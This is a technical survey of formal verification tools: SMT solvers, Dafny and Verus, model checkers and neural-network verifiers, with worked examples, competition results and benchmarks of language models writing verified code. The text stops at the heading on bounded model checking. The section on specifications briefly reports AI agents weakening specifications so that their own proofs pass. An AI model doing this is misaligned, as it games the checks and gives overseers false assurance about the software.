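# Formal verification tools for software and neural networks, and how to choose among them

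## What a verification tool claims and what its user must trust

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program, a hardware design or a neural network has a stated property for every input in a given range. Engineers use it where one failure can kill people or cost a great deal of money, as in operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and avionics, and researchers have spent the past decade extending it to neural networks. Software tools do most of the proving and report a short result, often just "verified". How much that result is worth depends on many things the tool doesn't show the user.

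The usual alternative is testing, which runs the system on one input at a time and checks each output. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 pairs of such integers, about 1.8 × 10^16, so at some tens of microseconds per multiplication a complete test would have taken more than 10,000 years. He concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes two exceptions. A tester can run a function with few enough inputs on all of them, or prove that all inputs in a class behave alike and then try one from each class. Most software allows neither, so a claim about all inputs has to come from reasoning about how the system is built.

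### A small network and three claims about it

The following network is small enough to work through by hand. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and computes

z1 = x1 + x2,  z2 = x1 − x2,  y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

where ReLU(z), the rectified linear unit, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Networks in real use have the same ingredients, weighted sums followed by a simple non-linear function, in many layers and with far more numbers. Here are three claims about the output:

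- y ≤ 3. This is true.
- y ≤ 2.5. This is also true, but harder to prove ("How neural-network verifiers work" has both proofs).
- y ≤ 1.5. This is false: at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both z1 and z2 equal 1, so y = 2.

A tester who tries the four corners of the input square gets y = 2, 2, 0 and 0. These results refute the third claim but leave the other two open, since some untried point might give 2.7. Even if a computer stores each input as a 32-bit number, there are about 4.5 × 10^18 input pairs, and testing all of them for this toy example would take over 140 years at a billion evaluations per second.

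### The basic terms

A *specification* is the precise statement of the property, including the inputs it covers. An example is "y ≤ 2.5 whenever x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1". Whether the claim is true depends on that range. If x1 may go up to 2, the claim is false, because x1 = 2, x2 = 0 gives y = 4. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form for networks as "if the input lies in one region, the output lies in another". The best-known case is robustness, where a classifier must give the same label to every input within a small distance of a chosen one.

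The tool reasons about a *model*, a mathematical description of the system. The three equations above are a model of a program that computes y on some chip, and they leave out details such as the chip's rounding. Logicians also use "model" for an assignment that makes a formula true, and machine-learning engineers use it for a trained network. Here, we call such an assignment a "solution" and the trained network "the network".

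Most automatic tools negate the claim and search for a violation. SMT-LIB (2026), the standard for the input language of SMT solvers, gives the underlying rule that a formula holds in every case exactly when its negation has no solution. To check the claim y ≤ 1.5, the tool therefore receives the input bounds, the three equations and the constraint y > 1.5. The answer is *sat* (satisfiable), which means the constraints have a solution. That solution, x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, is a *counterexample*, a concrete input that violates the property. If the constraint is y > 2.5 instead, the right answer is *unsat* (unsatisfiable), which means no solution exists and the property y ≤ 2.5 holds. Newcomers often misread "unsat" as bad news. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention in the yearly contest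 for neural-network verifiers, where the specification file defines what a counterexample would be and a tool proves the property by showing that the file has no solution.

A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat answer because it comes with a counterexample that can be run. Anyone can put 1 and 0 into the network and see that 2 comes out. The organisers of VNN-COMP do much the same, feeding each reported counterexample to a standard program for running networks. An unsat answer has no such input to test. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) calls a wrong unsat answer a spurious proof, which gives false assurance exactly where assurance matters.

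A *certificate* is a record of why the answer is right that a separate, simpler program, the *checker*, can go through step by step. Take the constraints a + b ≥ 3, a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1. A certificate for unsat could be a single instruction to add the last two, which gives a + b ≤ 2 and contradicts the first. With thousands of constraints, a solver may need hours to find the right combination, but the checker only has to add the constraints listed in the certificate and confirm the contradiction.

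*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a network verifier as *sound* if every property it reports as true is true, and *complete* if it reports every true property as true. A tool that reported y ≤ 1.5 as proved would be unsound. A tool whose rough estimates establish only that y never exceeds 3 will prove the first claim but must answer "unknown" to the second, although the second is true. That tool is sound but incomplete. Many network verifiers give up completeness to run faster. *FAME* (2026) describes the mechanism, in which the computed bounds always enclose the real values but may be too loose to settle the question. Completeness assumes unlimited time and memory, so a complete tool can still run into its time limit.

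Incompleteness also causes false alarms. The newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark gives an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program returns the element that precedes a given value in a list. Dafny correctly reported that the code read outside the list when the value came first. After that was fixed, Dafny reported that the code might read from an empty list. This cannot happen, because a list that contains the value is not empty, but Dafny needed a hint from the programmer to prove it.

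### Four families of tools

| Family (examples) | Input | Question answered | Automation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver (z3) | Logical formulas over numbers, bit-vectors, arrays and similar data | Do these formulas have a solution? | Full, though the solver may give up | sat with a solution, unsat (from some solvers with a certificate), or unknown |
| Model checker (CBMC, ESBMC) | A program or system model, and a property | Can any reachable state or run violate the property? | High; the user often sets limits, such as how many loop steps to explore | "Holds", possibly only up to a limit, or a run that violates the property |
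| Proof assistant (Lean, Isabelle/HOL) | Definitions, a theorem and a proof | Does this proof establish this theorem? | Checking is automatic; people or AI agents write the proof | An accepted theorem, or the step that failed |
| Neural-network verifier (α,β-CROWN) | A network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs | Does any input in the region break the condition? | Full, within limits of network size | "Holds", a counterexample, or unknown |

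The families overlap in practice. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, translates each program into queries for z3, and some network verifiers use general-purpose solvers for part of their work. Proof assistants differ in that they separate searching for a proof from deciding whether to accept it. In Lean, small programs called tactics produce a proof, and a compact *kernel* checks it. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) rely on this separation in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*. AI agents wrote most of their proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, but nobody has to trust the agents because the kernel rejects a bad proof regardless of who wrote it.

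### The parts of an AI component

"Verifying the AI" can mean verifying quite different things. Suppose a car has a network that takes the speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle and returns a braking command.

The trained network is a mathematical function with fixed weights. A specification for it might require at least half braking force whenever the distance is below ten metres and the speed is above some limit. Neural-network verifiers check whether a network meets this kind of specification.

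The code that runs a network can fail in ways that the network's mathematical definition does not capture. It can read outside an array, like any program, and it computes with numbers of limited precision. Manino and colleagues give an example with SoftSign, the function x / (|x| + 1), which some networks use instead of ReLU. Over the real numbers, a larger input to SoftSign never gives a smaller output. This is false of code that uses 32-bit arithmetic, where SoftSign(15) is 0.9375 but a slightly larger input, about 15.0000029, gives about 0.93749994.

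The monitor and mode logic around the network is ordinary software that checks the braking command, rejects implausible values and hands control to a simpler backup when something looks wrong. A typical specification requires the backup to take over within two cycles of an out-of-range command. This logic is much simpler than a network, so model checkers and program verifiers suit it well. A proof at this level still depends on other software. CopilotVerifier, the subject of *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026), checks generated C code for runtime monitors, but it first runs the code through the Clang compiler, and a bug in Clang could make its result wrong.

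The last thing to verify is the closed loop of network, car, brakes and road, in which each command changes the network's next input. "The car never hits the obstacle" is a property of the whole loop. To prove it, engineers also need a model of the physics, including masses, delays and friction. Even if the network provably brakes hard whenever it should, the car can still hit the obstacle if the road is icy and the engineers modeled a dry one.

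### From "verified" to "safe"

Between a tool's report and the safety of a system lie four links:

1. The specification: it has to express what people need from the system.
2. The encoding: the tool's input has to represent the system and the specification faithfully.
3. The tool: its answer has to be right for the input it received.
4. The match between model and artefact: the thing that runs has to behave as the model does.

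Everything that must be correct for a "verified" answer to be true makes up the *trusted base*, which runs through all four links.

Specifications are wrong more often than outsiders expect. The seL4 project, which maintains an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked correctness proof, warns that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial bugs, some of them years old, in the specifications of code that had already passed verification. Its remedy was to search for checks that no execution can reach, because such checks pass whatever the code does. A newer danger is that AI agents weaken a specification to make their own proofs succeed. Philipp guards against this by freezing each specification after an independent review, though he concedes that a wrong specification can be frozen too.

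The encoding is a weak point for networks in particular. A query to a network verifier usually consists of a property file in the VNN-LIB language and a network file in the ONNX format. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) note in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that ONNX has no formal semantics, that is, no mathematical definition of what a given file computes. The first version of VNN-LIB also gave users no way to specify whether the numbers in a query were real or floating-point, and solvers often assumed real numbers where the running network uses floating point. Version 2.0 adds number types and a formal semantics for the query, but the meaning of the network file must still be defined elsewhere.

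Verification tools are large programs with bugs of their own. Philipp found solvers, including z3, that reported unsat for problems that have solutions. Safety standards call for evidence that a tool can be trusted, which they call tool qualification.

A proof may not apply to the deployed system even when every earlier step is correct. Szász and colleagues illustrate this with the sum 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that rounds down, a computer working from left to right gets 0, because it cannot store 2^53 + 1 exactly. If it subtracts before adding the 1, it gets 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of additions from one run to the next, so a proof about a network over the real numbers concerns a different function from the one the deployed network computes.

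A careful project writes down its trusted base. The list in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the assumptions that hardware works as the formal model predicts and that devices do not bypass the processor to overwrite the kernel's memory. Ho and colleagues trust the Rust compiler, two programs that translate Rust into Lean, the Lean kernel, hand-written descriptions of processor instructions, and the specification itself. They also state that an attacker who measures timing may still learn secrets, because their theorems do not cover timing. Philipp attaches a "trust manifest" of this sort to every result. According to *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026), which covers software for zero-knowledge proofs, the verification tools themselves are the part of the trusted base that authors most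 easily under-report.

Lists of what a tool's user must trust show where to look for the remaining bugs. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces the compiler's known bugs to the specification and the unproved parts, mostly to the last stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions.

A case from April 2026 has the same pattern. AI agents had written lean-zip, a compression library, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any data below one gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem on its own would also hold for a program that returned its input unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports that another AI agent tested the library on malformed inputs in more than 105 million runs and found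 no memory errors in the library's own Lean code. The agent did find a crash in the code that reads archive headers, for which nobody had stated a theorem. It also found a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on and that every proof about such a program assumes is correct.

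## SMT solvers and the program verifiers built on them

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, where a *theory* is the set of rules for one kind of data, such as integers or arrays. Dafny, Verus and many other program verifiers rely on SMT solvers for their hardest work, so trusting a "verified" result also means trusting the solver's "unsat" result, which means that no values satisfy the formula it was given.

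### How a solver reaches an answer

Most SMT solvers use a scheme called CDCL(T). CDCL, or conflict-driven clause learning, is the usual algorithm of SAT solvers, which handle formulas made up only of true/false variables. The T stands for the theory. A SAT solver looks for true/false values that fit the formula's logical structure, and a *theory solver* checks whether any numbers fit those values.

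Take three constraints on the integers x and y:

- x ≥ 1
- y ≥ x
- x ≤ 0 or y ≤ 0

The solver first gives each comparison a true/false variable: A for x ≥ 1, B for y ≥ x, C for x ≤ 0 and D for y ≤ 0. The constraints become "A", "B" and "C or D". Each is a *clause*, a list of alternatives of which at least one must be true.

1. Boolean search: A and B must be true because each is the only item in its clause. Nothing forces C or D yet, so the SAT solver makes a decision and sets C to true.
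2. Theory check: the theory solver receives x ≥ 1, y ≥ x and x ≤ 0. No number is at least 1 and at most 0, so it reports a conflict between A and C.
3. Learned clause: the solver adds "not A or not C" and undoes its decision. As A is true, C must be false, and "C or D" then forces D to be true.
4. Second theory check: the constraints are now x ≥ 1, y ≥ x and y ≤ 0. The first two give y ≥ 1, which contradicts the third. The solver adds "not A or not B or not D".
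5. End: A and B are true, so the new clause forces D to be false, while "C or D" forces it to be true. No decision remains to undo, and the answer is unsat.

If the second constraint were y ≥ x − 1, the check in step 4 would succeed with x = 1 and y = 0, and the solver would report sat with those values.

Learned clauses make the method fast. In a formula with 100 other variables, "not A or not C" rules out all 2^100 assignments in which A and C are both true. The SAT solver also learns from conflicts that involve no numbers. Given "not p or q", "not p or r" and "not q or not r", making p true forces q and r to be true, which violates the last clause, so the solver learns "not p". The same search also works on small neural networks because a ReLU is a choice between two linear cases ("How neural-network verifiers work").

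### What the theory solvers do

Linear arithmetic allows sums of variables with constant factors, such as 3x + 2y ≤ 7, but not products of variables. Solvers handle it with a version of simplex, an optimisation algorithm. In step 4 above, simplex introduces s = y − x, so that y ≥ x becomes the simple bound s ≥ 0. It starts with every variable at 0, which violates x ≥ 1, so it raises x to 1. Now s is −1, which violates s ≥ 0. To raise s, simplex would have to raise y or lower x, but y is at its upper limit and x is at its lower one. The bounds on s, x and y therefore conflict, and the solver builds the learned clause directly from them.

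Over the real numbers, this procedure always ends with an answer. Over the integers, simplex may return a value such as x = 0.5, and the solver then adds the choice "x ≤ 0 or x ≥ 1" and continues searching. Linear integer arithmetic is still *decidable*, meaning that some algorithm settles every question in it. Non-linear arithmetic, which allows products of variables, is harder. Over the reals it is decidable, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. Over the integers no algorithm can settle every question, as Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970.

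Machine integers have a fixed number of bits and wrap around when a result gets too large. SMT solvers represent them as bit-vectors and mostly handle them by *bit-blasting*, which turns each bit into a true/false variable and each operation into a circuit that a chip might use for it. A SAT solver then searches for values of the variables that satisfy the resulting formula. This search always ends in principle because there are only finitely many bit patterns, but one 64-bit multiplication turns into thousands of gates.

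Bit-vectors matter because code that is right for mathematical integers can be wrong on a machine. Suppose a program computes the midpoint of two 8-bit unsigned numbers as (x + y)/2, in a language that keeps the sum at 8 bits. The midpoint m should never lie below both x and y. In the SMT-LIB language, the search for a violation reads:

```
(set-option :produce-models true)
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 8))
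(declare-const y (_ BitVec 8))
(define-fun m () (_ BitVec 8) (bvudiv (bvadd x y) #x02))
(assert (bvult m x))
(assert (bvult m y))
(check-sat)
(get-model)
```

The answer is sat, and x = 200, y = 100 is one solution. The sum 300 doesn't fit into 8 bits, so 300 − 256 = 44 remains, and half of that is 22. The sum overflows for every pair that adds up to more than 255, which is 32,640 of the 65,536 pairs, but a tester who tries only small numbers will never see it. If the user declares x and y as mathematical integers instead, the answer is unsat and the faulty code passes. A common repair, x + (y − x)/2, works when x ≤ y, but for x = 200 and y = 100 the subtraction wraps around and the result is 22 again.

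Program verifiers also need statements about all values, such as "a[i] ≥ 0 for every index i". A solver can't try every i, so it *instantiates* the statement by substituting particular values, usually ones that already occur in the query. If the query also contains a[7] < 0, the instance i = 7 gives a contradiction. An unsat result reached this way is sound because every instance follows from the general statement. If the instances run out without a contradiction, some other value might still produce one, so the solver often has to answer "unknown". Quantified statements over functions and integers are undecidable, so no solver can avoid this entirely. The other reasons for "unknown" are products of variables and the time limit.

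### Comparing the solvers

| Solver | Theories | Main strength | Licence | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | Nearly all in SMT-LIB, plus optimisation | Default solver of Dafny, Verus and F* | MIT | Microsoft Research |
| cvc5 | Nearly all in SMT-LIB, plus sets and finite fields | Quantifiers; detailed proofs | BSD | Stanford University, University of Iowa |
| Bitwuzla | Bit-vectors, floating point, arrays, functions | Machine-level data | MIT | Stanford University |
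| Yices2 | Arithmetic, bit-vectors, arrays, functions | Speed on queries without quantifiers | GPL | SRI International |
| MathSAT | Arithmetic, bit-vectors, floating point, arrays; no quantifiers | Interpolants | Closed source, free for research and evaluation | Fondazione Bruno Kessler, University of Trento |
| SMTInterpol | Linear arithmetic, arrays, functions, data types | Interpolants and proofs | LGPL | University of Freiburg |

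Interpolants are formulas that summarise why two parts of a query contradict each other, and some model checkers depend on them. A company can sometimes choose a solver early based on its licence, since commercial use of MathSAT requires permission and the GPL places conditions on distributing products that include Yices2.

SMT-COMP (2025), the yearly competition for SMT solvers, compares them on the same problems. In its main track, each solver gets one query at a time and has 1,200 seconds to answer it. The table gives the sequential scores for August 2025. "QF" in a name means the queries have no quantifiers.

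| Division or logic | Content | Queries | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QF_BV | Bit-vectors | 10,703 | Bitwuzla 10,498; Yices2 10,491; cvc5 9,938; Z3 8,945; SMTInterpol 2,917 |
| QF_ABV | Arrays and bit-vectors | 7,574 | Bitwuzla 7,555; Yices2 7,546; Z3 7,433; cvc5 7,337; SMTInterpol 5,804 |
| QF_Equality_LinearArith | Linear arithmetic with functions or similar data | 1,936 | SMTInterpol 1,798; cvc5 1,795; OpenSMT 1,778; Yices2 1,744 |
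| FP | Floating point with quantifiers | 1,334 | Bitwuzla 1,263; cvc5 1,245 |
| BV | Bit-vectors with quantifiers | 1,040 | cvc5 952; YicesQS 886; Bitwuzla 839 |
| Equality_MachineArith | Machine arithmetic with quantifiers | 8,931 | cvc5 5,168; SMTInterpol 2,695; Bitwuzla 937; MathSAT 393 |
| UFNIA | Non-linear integers with quantifiers | 6,313 | cvc5 3,772; iProver 1,774; SMTInterpol 1,032 |
| Equality | Functions and data types with quantifiers | 4,426 | cvc5 1,714; iProver 1,058 |

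Every entry in the table has an error score of zero. This is good evidence that the solvers are correct, but an error shows up only when an answer conflicts with a known one, and solvers with scores of zero have still had bugs ("Checkable proofs from SAT solvers, SMT solvers and model checkers").

The best SMT solvers answer nearly all queries that have no quantifiers. On quantified queries, cvc5 leads in most divisions but still fails to solve 40% of the UFNIA queries and over 60% of the Equality queries. In a logic that mixes arrays, bit-vectors, data types and non-linear arithmetic, cvc5 answered 1,479 of 2,520 queries at SMT-COMP. All of those answers were unsat, and 1,471 came within 24 seconds. If a developer's proof fails on such a query, a longer time limit is therefore unlikely to help much, and the solver will probably not produce a counterexample either.

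MathSAT competed only as part of UltimateEliminator, which removes quantifiers before it calls MathSAT. Z3 itself did not compete, but other groups entered modified versions of it, and the SMT-COMP rules for 2025 required them to submit the original as well. The table's figures for Z3 come from these non-competing entries, and it shows the best result where there were several. On 300 queries about linear integers with quantifiers, a modified version called Z3-alpha took first place with 232 solved, although the unmodified Z3 solved 234; cvc5 solved 223. Under the rules in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* (Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik, 2026), a modified solver can now win only if it beats its original by at least 10% on a score that combines running time and failures.

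The 2026 competition took place in July in Lisbon. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the SAtRes research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says that the group's own solver, Bitwuzllob, won the bit-vector contest on 64 processor cores by a wide margin. Bitwuzllob combines Bitwuzla with a SAT solver that spreads its work over many machines.

Program verifiers often keep one solver running and send it a stream of related queries, and SMT-COMP has a separate track for this use. On queries that mix functions, bit-vectors and arithmetic, Yices2 gave 17,283 correct answers, SMTInterpol 17,204 and cvc5 17,175, but SMTInterpol and cvc5 needed more than four times as much processor time.

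### From annotated code to solver queries

An SMT solver takes logical formulas as input, not programs. With the verifiers in the following table, a programmer writes claims next to the code, and the verifier translates both into formulas.

| Tool | Programs it verifies | Route to the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Its own language, which compiles to C#, Java, Go and others | Through the intermediate language Boogie to Z3 |
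| Verus | Rust | Directly to Z3 |
| F* | Its own functional language, which compiles to OCaml or C | To Z3, with optional hand-guided proof steps |
| Why3 | Its own language, WhyML | To many solvers, including Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3, or to a proof assistant |
| Frama-C (WP plug-in) | C with annotations in comments | Mostly through Why3 |
| SPARK | A subset of Ada | Through Why3 to Alt-Ergo, cvc5 and Z3 |

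This Dafny program doubles a number by repeated addition:

```
method Double(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == 2 * n
{
  var i := 0;
  s := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant s == 2 * i
  {
    s := s + 2;
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The *requires* line is the *precondition*, which every caller must meet. The *ensures* line is the *postcondition*, which must hold when the method returns if the precondition was met. Since n has no upper limit, the tool can't check every iteration of the loop, so it relies on the *loop invariant*, a claim that holds each time execution reaches the loop test.

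The tool turns code into formulas by working backwards. The *weakest precondition* of a piece of code is the least that must hold before it runs so that a given claim holds afterwards. For an assignment, the tool replaces the variable in the claim with the expression assigned to it. The invariant, 0 ≤ i ≤ n and s = 2i, must hold after the loop body. Stepping back over `i := i + 1` turns this into 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and s = 2(i + 1). Stepping back over `s := s + 2` then gives 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and s + 2 = 2(i + 1).

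The tool then produces *verification conditions*, formulas that together imply that the code meets its claims. This loop needs three:

- Entry: if n ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n and 0 = 2 · 0.
- Each turn: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n, s = 2i and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n and s + 2 = 2(i + 1).
- Exit: if 0 ≤ i ≤ n, s = 2i and i is not below n, then s = 2n.

The solver receives the negation of each condition, and if it returns unsat for all three, the method is correct whenever it finishes. Dafny separately proves that the loop ends, because an endless loop would satisfy any postcondition. The second condition depends on the choice of theory, because i < n implies i + 1 ≤ n over the integers but not over the reals, where i = 0.5 and n = 1 is a counterexample.

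If the programmer leaves out the claim i ≤ n, the proof fails at the loop's exit. The remaining invariant allows i to be 7 when n is 5, which would make s 14 instead of 10. The program never reaches that state, but the solver cannot rule it out because the invariant is its only information about the loop. The verifier handles method calls in the same way, checking the precondition at the call and using only the postcondition afterwards.

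A failed proof can therefore mean a bug in the code, a claim that is too weak, or a query that is too hard for the solver. *Your Proof Fails?* (2015) used testing to tell these apart in Frama-C. The researchers made small changes to verified C programs and tested 848 changed versions that the WP plug-in could not prove. For 776 of them, tests found an input on which the code violated its annotations. For another 48, tests traced the failure to a weak contract or loop invariant. The remaining 24 were left undiagnosed. Deliberate changes produce more real bugs than ordinary development does, so weak annotations are likely to cause a larger share of failed proofs in everyday work.

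### What a program verifier adds to the trusted base

The solver checks only the verification conditions, so the program that generates them must be correct. That program contains a description of the whole programming language, including how memory, arrays and method calls behave. An error in that description can turn a false claim about the code into a true formula, and checking the solver's answer would not reveal it. Why3, Frama-C and SPARK can send one condition to several solvers, which protects against a bug in one solver but not against an error in the translation, because all the solvers receive the same translation.

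Integer overflow is a frequent source of trouble. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, and the compiled code uses a library for large numbers, so the proof of `Double` holds for the compiled program. With unsigned 8-bit integers, s would wrap around to 0 at n = 128. Verus requires a proof that s + 2 fits into the chosen type, so the programmer would have to add the precondition n ≤ 127. Frama-C's WP plug-in generates conditions for run-time errors such as signed overflow only when the user enables them, so C code reported as "verified" may not have been checked for these errors.

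Users can also add to the trusted base by writing assumptions that the verifier accepts without proof, often as placeholders or to describe a library in another language. If an assumption is false, anything proved from it may be false too. A reviewer of a verified project should first do a text search of the source for these assumptions, which takes minutes. A precondition that no input can meet, such as n > 0 and n < 0, has a similar effect to a false assumption, because every postcondition then holds trivially. The compilers that turn Dafny or Rust into machine code have also not been proved correct.

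### Why a proof can break after a harmless edit

Renaming a variable or moving a function can make a proof that took two seconds run into the time limit. Researchers call this proof instability. It happens because solvers use heuristics to make decisions and choose quantifier instances, and these heuristics depend on details without logical meaning, such as the order of the formulas. A solver that finds the useful instance at once with one order may generate millions of useless ones with another.

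*Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) lists several causes of instability that earlier work had identified. One is non-linear arithmetic, which a solver can approach in many competing ways. Another is irrelevant facts in a query. A third is the *matching loop*, in which each instance of a statement triggers the next. For example, if a query contains f(1) and the statement "f(x) < f(f(x)) for every x", the solver adds f(1) < f(f(1)). The new term f(f(1)) then leads to another instance containing f(f(f(1))), and so on.

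*Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers* (2018) gives examples of programs that stopped verifying in Boogie, the intermediate language between Dafny and Z3. The proof of a binary search tree failed after the researchers swapped two postconditions. A solution to a problem from a verification contest failed after they joined two preconditions with "and". One program passed with an old version of Boogie but timed out with newer ones.

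In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) measured how common the problem is. They took queries from a bounded model checker, which examines program runs up to a set length; a symbolic execution engine, which runs programs on symbols instead of concrete inputs; and SMT-COMP. They produced many versions of each query, about 60,000 in all, changing only the order of the formulas, and ran them on Z3 and cvc5.

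They measured instability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean. They called a query unstable if this coefficient was at least 1 with 95% confidence or, where some versions timed out, if the share of solved versions was clearly between 5% and 95%. A query is "hard" if at least one of the two solvers had timed out on it.

| Origin of the queries | Selection | Unstable with cvc5 | Unstable with Z3 |
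|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | Random | 6% | 8% |
| Bounded model checking | Hard | 9% | 29% |
| Symbolic execution | Random | 9% | 0% |
| Symbolic execution | Hard | 7% | 1% |
| SMT-COMP | Random | 6% | 5% |
| SMT-COMP | Hard | 12% | 14% |

Each figure rests on only 100 to 150 queries, so a difference of two or three points means little. The queries also contain no Dafny or Verus proofs, and real edits change more than the order of formulas. However, *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* cites earlier work that found both solvers unstable on Dafny and F* queries. Even if only 1% of a large project's 2,000 verification conditions are unstable, some 20 proofs could fail after a solver update.

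Evans and colleagues found that, among queries whose versions all finished, slower queries were also more unstable. This gives developers a reason to split a slow proof into smaller lemmas before it breaks. Using a second solver can also help. Z3 took 11 seconds on average on the hard queries from symbolic execution, while cvc5 solved only 12% of their versions within 20 minutes. Instability also makes competition results less reliable. For example, SMTInterpol's lead of three queries over cvc5 in linear arithmetic could disappear if the organisers shuffled the files again.

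Researchers have tried to remove the cause by rewriting each query into a standard form before solving it, or by deleting facts that the proof doesn't need. Evans and colleagues propose choosing the fastest order, and estimate that this could cut Z3's time on hard model-checking queries by as much as 38% on average. They derived that number from the spread in running times, and nobody has yet built a tool that finds the fastest order in advance.

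When instability breaks a proof, the solver returns "unknown" or times out, so the developer loses time but soundness is preserved. The indirect danger is that a team under pressure may silence the failure with an unproved assumption.

### How well language models write verified code

Writing annotations is the laborious part of this kind of verification, and language models have become good at writing some of them. The longest-running measure is DafnyBench, which tests whether a model can restore the invariants and other proof hints removed from a Dafny program. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports that the best model solved 68% of these tasks in June 2024 and 89% in September 2025. Together, the models in the later test solved 96%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that DafnyBench leaves out much of the real work,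 including repairing faulty specifications and writing proofs that depend on the rest of a large project.

*Vericoding* is a harder task, in which the model gets only a formal specification and must write both the code and the proof. In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* reported success rates of 82.2% in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. The paper suggests that Verus is harder because its specifications use mathematical numbers while the running code uses Rust's machine integers, so the model must handle overflow. Verus is also newer, and models have seen less of it in training. For Lean, the paper suggests that the lower rate may reflect models' training on mathematics rather than programs, as well as the test set-up, which showed the model the state of its proof only five times per task. On a new set of Lean tasks about numerical functions, the success rate was 7.6%.

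The strongest models in that test, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, date from summer 2025, so newer models probably do better. The Lean figure in particular looks out of date now that AI agents have written most of the Lean proofs about SymCrypt.

Results are much weaker when the model starts from a plain-language description. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on 11 programming problems described in words, asking for verified Dafny code. Without further help, the best model, Gemma 4-31B, produced a program that Dafny accepted for 6 of the 11 problems within five attempts. Five of the seven models solved none. The sample is tiny and leaves out the leading commercial models. The model also writes the specification in this task, so Dafny's acceptance shows only that the code meets that specification, which may misstate the problem.

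## Model checkers

A model checker works out which states a system can reach and checks the property in each of them. This is meant to avoid the handwritten loop invariants that Dafny and Verus need before they can prove anything about a loop. Some model-checking algorithms cover every possible run and others only the first few steps, so "no error found" can mean that the property always holds or only that it holds for those steps.

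### States, runs and properties

A *state* consists of the values of all variables at one moment, and a *transition* is one step from a state to the next. A *run* is a sequence of transitions that begins in an initial state. A state is *reachable* if some run leads to it.

The code below is a small monitor for a braking network. In each cycle it reads a flag that is true if the network's command looked unsafe. After three such commands in a row, it hands control to the backup.

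```
c = 0; mode = NET;
while (true) {
  unsafe = read_flag();
  if (mode == NET) {
    if (unsafe) c = c + 1; else c = 0;
    if (c == 3) mode = BACKUP;
  }
  assert(c <= 3);
}
```

If c is an 8-bit number, there are 256 × 2 = 512 combinations of counter and mode. Only four are reachable at the end of a cycle: (0, net), (1, net), (2, net) and (3, backup). The counter stops changing in backup mode.

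The assertion c ≤ 3 is a *safety property*, a requirement that nothing bad ever happens. A finite run is enough to violate it. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, and only an endless run can violate it. An example is "the mode eventually becomes backup", which is false here because the monitor stays in (0, net) forever if no flag is ever true. In a system with finitely many states, a counterexample to a liveness property is a path that leads into a loop. Engineers can often replace a liveness property with a safety property that has a deadline, such as "after three unsafe flags in a row, the mode is backup".

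### Searching all reachable states

*Explicit-state search* visits the states one at a time and stores each new one. From (0, net), the monitor can go to (0, net) or (1, net). From (1, net), it can go to (0, net) or (2, net). From (2, net), it can go to (3, backup), which leads only to itself. No new states remain and c ≤ 3 holds in all four, which proves the property for runs of any length.

The main weakness of this method is the number of states it may have to store. Twenty independent monitors with four states each have 4^20 reachable combined states, about 1.1 trillion. At 23 bytes per combined state, storing them all would take about 25 terabytes. Model checkers reduce the number by skipping redundant orderings of steps that don't affect each other, but many systems are still too large to check.

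*Symbolic search* works with whole sets of states. It can store a set as a binary decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests on single bits that stores identical parts only once. The monitor's four reachable states are those in which the upper six bits of c are 0 and the mode is backup exactly when the lower two bits are both 1. A diagram for this set needs 10 tests. For twenty monitors it needs 200, although the set has over a trillion states. The search starts with the initial state and keeps adding all successors of the current set until the set stops growing. Like explicit-state search, it then gives a full proof.

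Decision diagrams run out of memory when the rule has no compact form. Their size depends heavily on the order of the tests. If the diagram for twenty monitors tests all the counters before any of the modes, it needs more than a million nodes to record which counters stand at 3. For the multiplication of two numbers, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of bits, whatever the order of the tests. This makes decision diagrams a poor choice for neural networks, which consist largely of multiplications.

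### Bounded model checking

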